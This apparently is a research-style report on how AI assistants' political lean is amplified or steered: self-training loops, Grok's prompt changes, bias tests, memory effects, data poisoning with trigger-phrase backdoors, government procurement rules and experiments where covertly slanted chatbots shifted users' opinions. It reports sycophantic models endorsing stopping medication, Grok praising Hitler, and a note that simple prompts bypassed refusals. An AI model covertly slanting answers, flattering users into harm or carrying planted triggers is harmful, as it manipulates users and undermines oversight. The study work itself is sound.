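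Their procedure begins by fine-tuning an initial model on a small set of examples of the trait, which gives the seed model. The seed model writes the first synthetic dataset, $D_1$. Each cycle $j$ then consists of two steps:

$$M_j = \text{FT}(M_{\text{initial}}, D_j), \qquad D_{j+1} \sim M_j$$

In each cycle, the researchers fine-tune the initial model on the latest dataset, then use the resulting model to generate the next dataset. Because every cycle restarts from the initial model, the trait can pass from one cycle to the next only through the generated text.

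GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score $s$ rose at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth cycle or later:

$$\max_{j \ge 4}\,\big[s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\big] \ge 15$$

A seed model with a score of 40 would therefore have to reach 55. The team set the threshold high enough to exclude random variation between runs, but it also excludes slow drift, which could matter for a political lean. GPT-2's share of right-leaning articles rose 13.9 points, from 53.7% to 67.6%, which would have narrowly missed a 15-point threshold. The comparison is rough because a share of articles is not the same measure as a judge's score, but the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

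In chat-style fine-tuning, traits usually faded or stayed level. With 250 or 1,000 new examples per cycle, the bliss trait remained roughly constant, and in other runs it lasted for 20 cycles without growing. Some traits did grow, but small changes to the setup usually prevented it. The lucky trait grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples, but with 26 it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Attempts to reproduce several cases of amplification with new random seeds succeeded in 43 of 170 runs that reused the original seed model, but in only 1 of 170 when the seed model was also retrained.

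The second set of experiments used free-form documents instead of chat answers to imitate pretraining on web text at a small scale. Roe and colleagues tested bliss, misalignment and Nvidia pessimism in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification: five for bliss, two for misalignment and five for Nvidia pessimism. In the clearest examples, the trait grew when each cycle used 30 documents but stayed level or faded with 50.

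The mathematics of supervised fine-tuning suggests why copying has so little effect. Suppose a model trains on random samples of its own answers. Averaged over all possible answers $y$, the updates cancel out, because the probabilities always sum to one:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0$$

If training instead restarts from the initial model, a perfect result would be a copy of the previous model. In practice the copy is imperfect, and with only 30 documents, chance can strengthen or weaken a trait. The cancellation fails if someone selects among the answers, or if the model always writes its most probable answer, as GPT-2 did.

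### The cost to coherence

When traits did grow in these experiments, the text usually deteriorated. The lucky model ended up writing little except emojis, and the hopeless one apologised repeatedly. Roe and colleagues see this as natural protection, because a trait that grows only as the text deteriorates is self-defeating.

The protection is incomplete. Some sycophantic models remained superficially fluent while they praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. A partisan model might stay fluent too, since people can argue for strong political views in ordinary prose.

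Repeated training on a model's own output can also increase social bias. In a study of gender bias, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on professional biographies it had written. In one setting, each biography began with the first 30 tokens of a real one, and each training cycle started from the weights produced by the previous cycle. After one cycle, the model's score on a general measure of social bias rose from 0.51 to 0.65, while its score on a broad knowledge test barely changed (42.1% to 42.0%). By the fifth cycle, the bias score had reached 1.02, twice its original value, and the knowledge score had fallen to 32.1%.

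The increase therefore began before ordinary ability tests showed a problem. But when the model wrote biographies from a few examples instead, the gap between its accuracy on men's and women's occupations grew at first, then returned almost to its starting level after five cycles.

### Why repeated preference training is different

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favour one answer over another, so the updates don't cancel out as they do when a model is trained to copy its own answers. Roe and colleagues used DPO to simulate a company that keeps updating its assistant because users prefer the latest version. They first gave Qwen3-4B a trait. In each later cycle, they trained the latest model further, with its own answers as preferred and the initial model's answers as rejected.

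The shift can accumulate in this procedure for two reasons. Each cycle starts from the weights the previous one produced, and the comparison with the initial model keeps pushing the model away from where training began. DPO normally limits how far a model drifts from a reference model, but here the reference is the latest model, so the limit moves with it. If each cycle can raise a trait by 5 points, eight cycles could raise it by 40, even though no single cycle moves the model far from its reference.

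Bliss and the lucky trait grew strongly under this procedure, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. The judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter in some runs. Traits grew across many training settings, whereas in the copying experiments growth often depended on a few examples or the random seed.

Amplification mostly disappeared when the researchers restarted from the initial model in every cycle. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, but the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. Continuing from the latest weights was not enough by itself to amplify the trait, since the researchers found no significant effect when a model trained continually on its own documents without rejected answers.

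If a developer updated an assistant every few weeks on users' ratings, and those users consistently preferred answers with a certain political slant, each update could strengthen that slant. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't measure it. Its main runs used at most 160 pairs per cycle, and the preference always favoured the newer model, whereas real users disagree about politics. Restarting from an earlier model would be a simple precaution, but the developer would also lose the other improvements made since then.

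### When users are part of the loop

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) adds people to the loop, since an assistant can influence their opinions before developers collect those opinions as training data. The paper argues that this could make a whole population confident in a false belief and reduce the variety of its opinions.

The mathematical model has one assistant and $N-1$ users who all try to estimate the same quantity. The users make their own noisy observations and tell the assistant what they believe. The assistant combines their beliefs and reports the result, which each user treats as independent evidence. But the report already contains the user's own opinion, so the user counts that opinion twice, and the assistant counts it again in the next report.

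Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the assistant gives to each user's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight that users give to the assistant's. The group settles on a false value when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 cross the threshold. The users' estimates approach the truth below the threshold, but above it repeated opinions gain weight exponentially while real observations accumulate at a steady rate, so new evidence arrives too slowly to correct an early error. Larger populations need smaller weights to cross the threshold, but Qiu and colleagues note that people also tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

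The team also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano playing people with different views and another copy playing a trusted authority. The authority read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the others then revised their views. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and were mostly political. One was whether the Supreme Court's Citizens United ruling on campaign spending had harmed American politics. Over 200 rounds, opinions on every topic converged near one end of the scale.

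The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement among simulated people, but not that it would among real people. All the participants were the same model, so they may have shared a preferred answer from the start. The researchers also told them how much to trust the authority, and no participant introduced new facts. No model's weights changed, so the simulation tests the exchange of opinions without retraining.

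Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. It fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they could study. When they tracked individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

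The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. New versions may have attracted different uses. Variety also doesn't measure political lean, since users could discuss fewer subjects without moving left or right, or move right while discussing as many as before. An AI company could run a better test by randomly assigning users to different versions and tracking their opinions.

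### Musk's plan to retrain Grok

Elon Musk has proposed retraining a model on its own output for an openly political purpose. In June 2025 he was unhappy with how Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, answered divisive questions. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* quotes his plan to have the next Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", after which xAI would retrain the model on the result. Musk also asked users of his social network X for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, and the replies included Holocaust denial.

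Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with more than 800,000 articles, is the closest thing to the first step that the company has made public. According to the European fact-checking network EDMO, Musk had said that Grok would go through Wikipedia's one million most popular articles and add, change or delete content. He described Grok as reading a page and deciding what is true, partly true, false or missing (Fortune, 2025). Grok rewrote some articles completely and left others almost identical to Wikipedia's. Readers can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects.

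Grokipedia, xAI's published encyclopedia, falls far short of all human knowledge. xAI has published no account of the second step, retraining a Grok model on a rewritten corpus. Grokipedia is therefore evidence that a company can rewrite reference works on a large scale, but not that doing so changed Grok's political lean. Other changes to Grok's answers, such as edits to its standing instructions, don't depend on this cycle of rewriting and retraining.

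If xAI did carry out the plan, a single round could be enough to shift the model. Chen and colleagues shifted GPT-3.5 substantially with about 1,000 slanted answers, without any amplification. The size of the effect would depend on how slanted the new text was and how much of the training data it replaced. Experiments with a few thousand articles or fewer can't show how large it would be for a large model's entire pretraining corpus.

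The finding that copying changes little offers only limited reassurance, because rewriting involves selection. In the copying experiments, nobody removed statements that conflicted with a model's leanings, but Grok would remove them whenever it misclassified an opposing view as an error. This selection makes the plan resemble preference training, although the model would learn only from the corrected text and not from a comparison with the original.

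Whether the lean kept growing would depend partly on which text Grok rewrote in each round. Suppose it shifts any text it edits 5 points to the right. The third edition would be 15 points to the right of the human original if Grok edited its own previous edition each time, but only 5 points if it always started from the original. Grok has partly been editing its own text, since by December 2025 it was proposing more than three quarters of the changes to Grokipedia. But it might also leave its earlier text alone, in which case the shift would stop. None of these experiments tested a loop of this kind.

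Keeping the human originals in the training data would probably help, as it did with GPT-2 when the original articles were politically balanced. Musk's plan would leave those originals out, since he objected to training on "uncorrected data".

Grokipedia can also influence models that xAI does not control. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times* describes a test in which GPT-5.2 cited the encyclopedia nine times in its answers to more than a dozen questions, and reports that Claude had cited it too. The chatbots were looking up a web page, which does not change their weights. But if other developers train on Grokipedia, its slant and errors could become part of their models. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, was still finding many errors a year after the launch.

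## Who can steer a deployed assistant

Researchers who steer a model in a laboratory choose the training data and can test the model before and after training. Four kinds of actors can steer an assistant that the public already uses. They differ in what they can change and how much of it users can see.

| Actor | Can change | Needs | What a user can see | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, system prompt, search, memory | Only its own staff | Whatever the developer publishes | Grok's prompt changes in 2025 |
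| Business that adapts a model | Its own instructions, and the weights if it can fine-tune | A few hundred examples and a small budget | Usually just the brand | Experiments, with Gab's Arya as the nearest product |
| Data contributor | A small part of the training text | Text that gets past the developer's filters | Nothing | Mostly experiments |
| Government | Conditions of sale or operation | Buying power or legal authority | The rules, but rarely their effect | US procurement terms, Chinese content rules |

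### Grok's instructions, training and search

Grok is the best-documented case of a developer changing its assistant's politics. Musk has publicly complained about its answers, and xAI has published some of Grok's system prompts. The chatbot now belongs to Musk's company SpaceX.

In February 2025, users asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spreads the most misinformation on X. They found an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without approval.

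Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes what followed. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts from then on. In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI temporarily took it offline. Musk said this happened because Grok had been too eager to please its users.

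The New York Times tested the prompts more systematically by putting 41 political questions to Grok through its API, which lets other programs query the model directly, and repeating them under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025)). If the underlying model stayed the same throughout, a few sentences of instructions shifted most of the answers, though many moved left, contrary to what Musk wanted.

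Changes to Grok's training are much harder to establish. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, users noticed that it searched for Musk's posts before answering political questions. *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that outside developers reproduced the behaviour in new chats but could only guess whether fine-tuning or hidden instructions had caused it. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025), the company responded by adding a line to the prompt saying that answers should come from Grok's own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". This fix doesn't reveal the cause, because a prompt can suppress a habit that came from training. The cause of Grok's July posts about Hitler is also hard to establish. They came soon after a published change to the prompt, but xAI may also have made private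 changes, as MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* points out.

A developer also controls what the model finds when it searches the web. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, both with web search, whom to vote for in 479 American races and told them to name one candidate. When they named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. These percentages exclude the many refusals. By the counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), GPT named a Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok named a Republican in 66%.

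The models also used different sources. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers and X in 41%, while GPT often used Wikipedia and the Associated Press, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. Parikh then turned off search for 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of them. Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh suggests that GPT's preference is in its weights, while Grok's depends largely on its searches and sources.

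That is plausible, but the evidence has two gaps. A refusal doesn't show which side the weights favour. Also, UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. If those tokens contain instructions about politics or search, they could be the source of Grok's preference.

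Most users would not have seen these recommendations, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. Parikh says simple prompts could get around the refusals.

### Two assistants with a conservative brand

Some companies advertise their assistants' politics. An xAI spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence" in Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya with Christian values and conservative principles.

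The Washington Post tested both, along with four mainstream models, in June 2026. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) took its questions from a study by researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, that study put 30 questions to 24 models and tried to get answers like those typical users see. The Post queried the models through an API, with a system prompt that limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. Schaul, the reporter, marked each answer by hand as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. To check for consistency, the Post asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model sort the answers. The model's labels matched Schaul's 98% of the time.

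| Model | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | not given | not given |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | not given | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The figures come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Business Today. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its percentages still amount to 12 left-leaning answers and 10 right-leaning ones out of 30 questions, a difference that could easily be chance. Arya's results are harder to dismiss as chance, because it gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

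OpenAI told the Post that it could not reproduce the findings. It had earlier told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias. That figure is not directly comparable to the findings, because OpenAI's evaluations included real traffic, where most conversations have nothing to do with politics.

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, challenges the test itself. Its author repeated the experiment on two of the models, removing one feature at a time. These are the shares of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

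| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's prompt | close to the Post's 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe if fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One fringe question was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

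A 30-word limit leaves little room to present a second side. The prompt also included an instruction not to give "the essay" a title, and the author suspects that the word "essay" encouraged the model to argue for one side. The evidence for this is weak because the differences between wordings were within the margin of error.

An answer can present both sides and still lean one way. Two newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic also judged which way the answers in the last condition leaned overall. They placed 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left. They rated 81.1% of Claude's answers even-handed. The judges came from the same companies as the models they judged, but they checked each other's scores. The Post's figure of 80% therefore exaggerates how one-sided GPT-5.5 is in ordinary use, but the model does lean left.

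### Why the conservative assistants still lean left

The critique did not retest Grok or Arya, and the fringe questions could distort their scores even more. Most conservatives would also oppose wars of conquest or a ban on labour unions, so a model that answered like them could get a left-leaning score on every such question.

The Post may also have missed some of the steering because it supplied its own system prompt through the API. If Gab put Arya's conservatism mainly into its app's instructions, the test might not have included them.

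Even so, these products are much less conservative than fine-tuning could make them. Chen and colleagues and Rozado both made models lean clearly right with little data or money, so a shortage of either is evidently not the reason.

Keeping a model at its new political position while it remains a useful general assistant may be harder. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their output. A company that trains each new version on such data would get the usual left lean back every time and have to steer the model again. Strong steering also hurts a company commercially, as it did when xAI had to take Grok offline. Companies may therefore settle for light steering that changes only some answers.

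Grok's answer on trans rights was exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's public position, which The Decoder sees as a sign of topic-by-topic intervention. A single match is weak evidence, since a third of Grok's answers were exclusively right-leaning. But such uneven results are common. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that the newer conservative ones performed unevenly. Only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

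The Post's test is better evidence that xAI and Gab have steered their models lightly than that lasting steering is impossible, because neither company has shown what a determined effort would produce.

### The same assistant in different accounts

Tests through an API miss another influence on the answers, the user's own history. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations when it answers a new question, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy measured the political effect of this in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections and reported early results in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

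The team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The researchers first asked participants about their politics but did not share the answers with ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT questions through their own accounts about the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

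Two LLM judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of whether memory was on. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so two answers can differ even when memory is off. The team measured this variation by comparing the two answers without memory, then checked how much more an answer with memory differed from one without it.

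The extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. ChatGPT made an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions that asked for one. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, and the judges found no substantial difference in tone or sources.

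The effect is small, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change as they refine the analysis. The estimate may also be too low, since ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even when memory is off. The direction of the effect fits Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' finding that models adjusted their answers to a user's stated ideology, though in the Princeton study ChatGPT had to infer the ideology from old conversations.

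In this case, nobody has to intend the slant. OpenAI designed the memory system, but the user's own messages determine which way the answers move. A user could detect the change only by asking the same question several times with memory on and off, because a single comparison would not reveal a difference of 0.1 points.

### Businesses that adapt a model

A business that builds a product on another company's model can write its own system prompt and choose which documents the model uses. If the developer sells fine-tuning, or if the weights are public, the business can also change the model itself. Customers usually see only the product's name, and may not know which model it runs on or what data the business used to tune that model.

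Companies have sold fine-tuning services for years, and Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's. In October 2025 Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open models with LoRA. A business can also download an open model and train it on rented hardware, with no fine-tuning provider to inspect the data.

These services' rules mostly cover what customers do with a model. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. They do not require a fine-tuned model to be politically neutral. A campaign that tuned a chatbot to win votes would break these rules, but a consultancy would not break them if its workplace chatbot had drifted left. Moderation checks on the training data are also unlikely to catch that drift.

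Arya is the closest thing to a documented case, but its published descriptions don't show how much of its outlook comes from fine-tuning and how much from instructions. Evidence for unintended shifts comes only from experiments. This is weak reassurance because a company that never tests its chatbot on politics would have no reason to notice such a shift, and its customers would have nothing to compare the answers with.

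### People who supply or plant training data

People outside the company can influence a model through the text it learns from. Some are invited to do so, such as the contractors and users who rate answers. Musk invited everyone on X to contribute when he asked for "divisive facts". Czopek checked the replies and found claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Covid vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is not known whether xAI trained on any of them.

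Outsiders may plant text in a model's training data without the developer's permission. They need to publish it where the developer's web crawler will find it, and it has to survive filtering. They can't see the rest of the training data or test the result before release, so they have far less control than someone who fine-tunes a model.

The amount of text may not be the main obstacle. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number hardly depended on the size of the model or of its training set. But the trigger phrase was rare, so no other training text counteracted the planted documents. The web already has a lot of text about most political subjects, so 250 documents would probably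 have much less effect on a model's political opinions.

The best-known real attempt is by a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda. In March 2025, the ratings company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of its tests. Several chatbots cited the network's pages directly, which suggests that the claims came from web search rather than training. Planted text can reach users this way without changing any weights, but a citation gives them a chance to notice the source. If the text had entered the training data instead, users would not see where the claims came from.

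### American procurement rules

Governments can steer assistants by setting conditions for the companies that make them. The United States has done so as a customer. Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. The order covers only the language models that federal agencies buy, and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private marketplace.

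Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

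The last condition is looser than it sounds, because a vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. An openly partisan model might therefore pass that part of the rule. The word "intentionally" also excludes much of what this kind of model does, since nobody intends a lean that comes from web text or from a dataset's unexpected side effect.

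Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into instructions for agencies. Russell Vought heads the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and this memorandum repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Every vendor must supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including:

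- system prompts and the results of bias tests
- any fine-tuning or filters added by a vendor that did not develop the model
- any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules

The disclosures that could reveal steering are optional. The compulsory documents would probably not have exposed Graham and colleagues' right-leaning economics model, whose score on mathematics problems was almost unchanged. Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

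Agencies have since applied the policy in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, drafted a contract clause that included the "unbiased AI principles". In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of the draft. The final version took effect on October 19, 2026. It drops most of the neutrality wording, including the ban on partisan judgments, and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

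The GSA can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The deadline applies even to a contractor that integrates someone else's model and depends on the developer to learn about changes, as Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains.

The Pentagon kept the original principles. Harper (2026) writes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that its guidance of October 20, 2026 makes compliance mandatory and provides model contract language that officials can adapt to each purchase. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output may have broken the rules.

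These documents show what the government can demand, but so far they are not evidence that any model has changed its answers as a result. In the Post's test, 11 months after the order, five of the six models still gave only left-leaning arguments on at least 40% of the questions.

### China's content rules

China regulates services offered to the public, so its rules reach much further than the American ones. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. Providers must also use training data from lawful sources, and services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment.

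In February 2024, a national standards committee issued a technical document on how to check the data. Developers must sample each source before they collect from it, and must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, which includes violations of core socialist values. The document also calls for two sets of test questions, one that the model should refuse to answer and one that it should answer. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system and history, so a developer can't comply by making the model avoid politics altogether.

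These rules apply to the choice of training text, the model's later training and the filters on a finished service. Someone abroad who downloads a Chinese model gets the weights without the filters, so the rules affect that copy only through its training. A left–right test is a poor way to detect that influence. DeepSeek's model scored close to OpenAI's on the Post's American questions, but those questions don't test how it would describe the Chinese Communist Party or Taiwan.

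### Should a government define neutrality?

The first argument for official standards is that governments are large customers. An agency that uses a model to answer the public has good reason to ask whether somebody has slanted it, and an ordinary user can't find out. Neutrality is also popular. In the study that supplied the Post's questions, a representative sample of 10,000 Americans preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's position.

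One objection is that the people in power will define neutrality to suit themselves. The executive order's examples of ideology are all ideas associated with the left, such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. Some Democrats fear that the order will push models to the right, and according to the LessWrong critique, exaggerated reports of left-wing bias could help the government coerce companies into making that shift. Vague terms make it easier for officials to impose their own definition of neutrality. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, warns that officials could apply the Pentagon's broad language unevenly.

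Many scholars also object that no position is neutral, and that a middle position tends to benefit the stronger side. Gemini was the most balanced model in the Post's test, and also the only one to offer an argument for military conquest. The order's two principles can also conflict. On a question such as the harm done by tariffs, the evidence may favour one party, so a balanced summary may mislead readers.

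Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes that the public judge whether an answer is neutral. As many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should say the answer fairly includes their perspective, with equal approval from both sides. If 70% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans approve of an answer, it passes, but it fails if 90% of one party and 50% of the other approve, even though the average is the same.

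This is easier to test than "ideological dogmas", and officials would have less room to favour their own side. But someone still has to decide which topics are controversial and who counts as a side. Disclosure rules avoid that problem, because a government can require vendors to reveal their system prompts, fine-tuning and bias tests without deciding where the political centre is. Both the OMB memorandum and the executive order contain the beginnings of such a rule.

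## What a slanted assistant does to its users

A slant in a chatbot's answers matters politically if it changes what people believe or decide. Most chatbots lean to one side. This lean differs from following an instruction to argue openly for a position someone has chosen. It also differs from slanting help without saying so, for example by suggesting more money for the police when a user has only asked for comments on a draft budget.

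A large effect in one of these situations doesn't imply a large effect in the others. Someone who argues with a campaign's chatbot knows that the campaign wants their vote. Someone who asks for help with a budget has no reason to be on guard, but may never ask about anything the slant affects.

### Political opinions and a city budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested hidden slant on 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats recruited online. Each person was randomly given a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without knowing it might be biased. The researchers created the slant with hidden instructions, some written for the specific topics of the experiment, so it was probably stronger than a slant that a company might introduce by accident through fine-tuning.

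In the first task, people gave their opinions on two obscure subjects, asked the chatbot about them, and then gave their opinions again on a seven-point scale. Conservatives usually support one of the subjects, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), and liberals usually support the other, such as the Lacey Act (a wildlife law from 1900).

The chatbots mostly moved people's views toward the chatbot's slant, even among members of the other party. On the conservative subjects, Democrats who used the conservative model had 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift, compared with Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal model had 2.2 times the odds of a more liberal shift. On the liberal subjects, the conservative model raised the odds of a conservative shift about fourfold in both parties, but the liberal model had no more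 effect than the neutral one. These figures are odds ratios calculated from the published regression coefficients.

The neutral model had already moved participants from both parties to the left on those liberal subjects. This is a rare hint of how an unsteered model affects its users, but it is hard to interpret because everyone in the experiment used a chatbot. People may have approved of the Lacey Act simply because they learned what it was.

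In the second task, people played a mayor dividing the remaining city funds among four services. They submitted a first draft to the chatbot, read its feedback, discussed it and then made a final decision. The table gives the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot opposed their party:

| | Public safety | Veterans | Education | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
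| Democrats with the conservative model | +3.0 | +5.5 | −5.7 | −2.7 |
| Republicans with the liberal model | −6.6 | −1.8 | +5.0 | +3.4 |

All eight changes are in the direction of the chatbot's slant. Four differ significantly from the changes among people who used the neutral model: veterans and education for Democrats, and public safety and education for Republicans.

In the first task, people mostly used the chatbot as a search engine, and only about 6% asked for its opinion. In the second, 48% asked what it thought of the budget. The slanted models used much the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as citizens' safety or a more equitable society. A user who checked each sentence for falsehoods could easily have missed the slant.

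The experiment measured only immediate effects, after about five messages on average, so it doesn't show whether the new opinions lasted. Once a council adopts a budget, though, the money is spent even if the mayor's opinions later change back.

### Writing assistants with opinions

Assistants that suggest the next words as a person types can introduce an opinion without any conversation about politics. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue that it is good, and others with one set up to argue that it is bad. The assistant's opinion influenced both the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the writers' answers to a later survey about social media.

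Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) later covered more political subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the subjects included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for felons. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, and most did not realise that the suggestions were biased.

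*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that people who write with an assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the assistant's. They may never think of an argument the assistant doesn't suggest. People may also adjust their stated attitudes to match what they have just written, which would produce a shift even if they found the suggestions unconvincing.

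These experiments show that a hidden slant can influence users through ordinary help with writing. But the researchers chose what people wrote about and measured their attitudes soon afterward. Most of what people write with an assistant is presumably email and other text with no political content, where a slant about the death penalty would not come up.

### Models told to persuade

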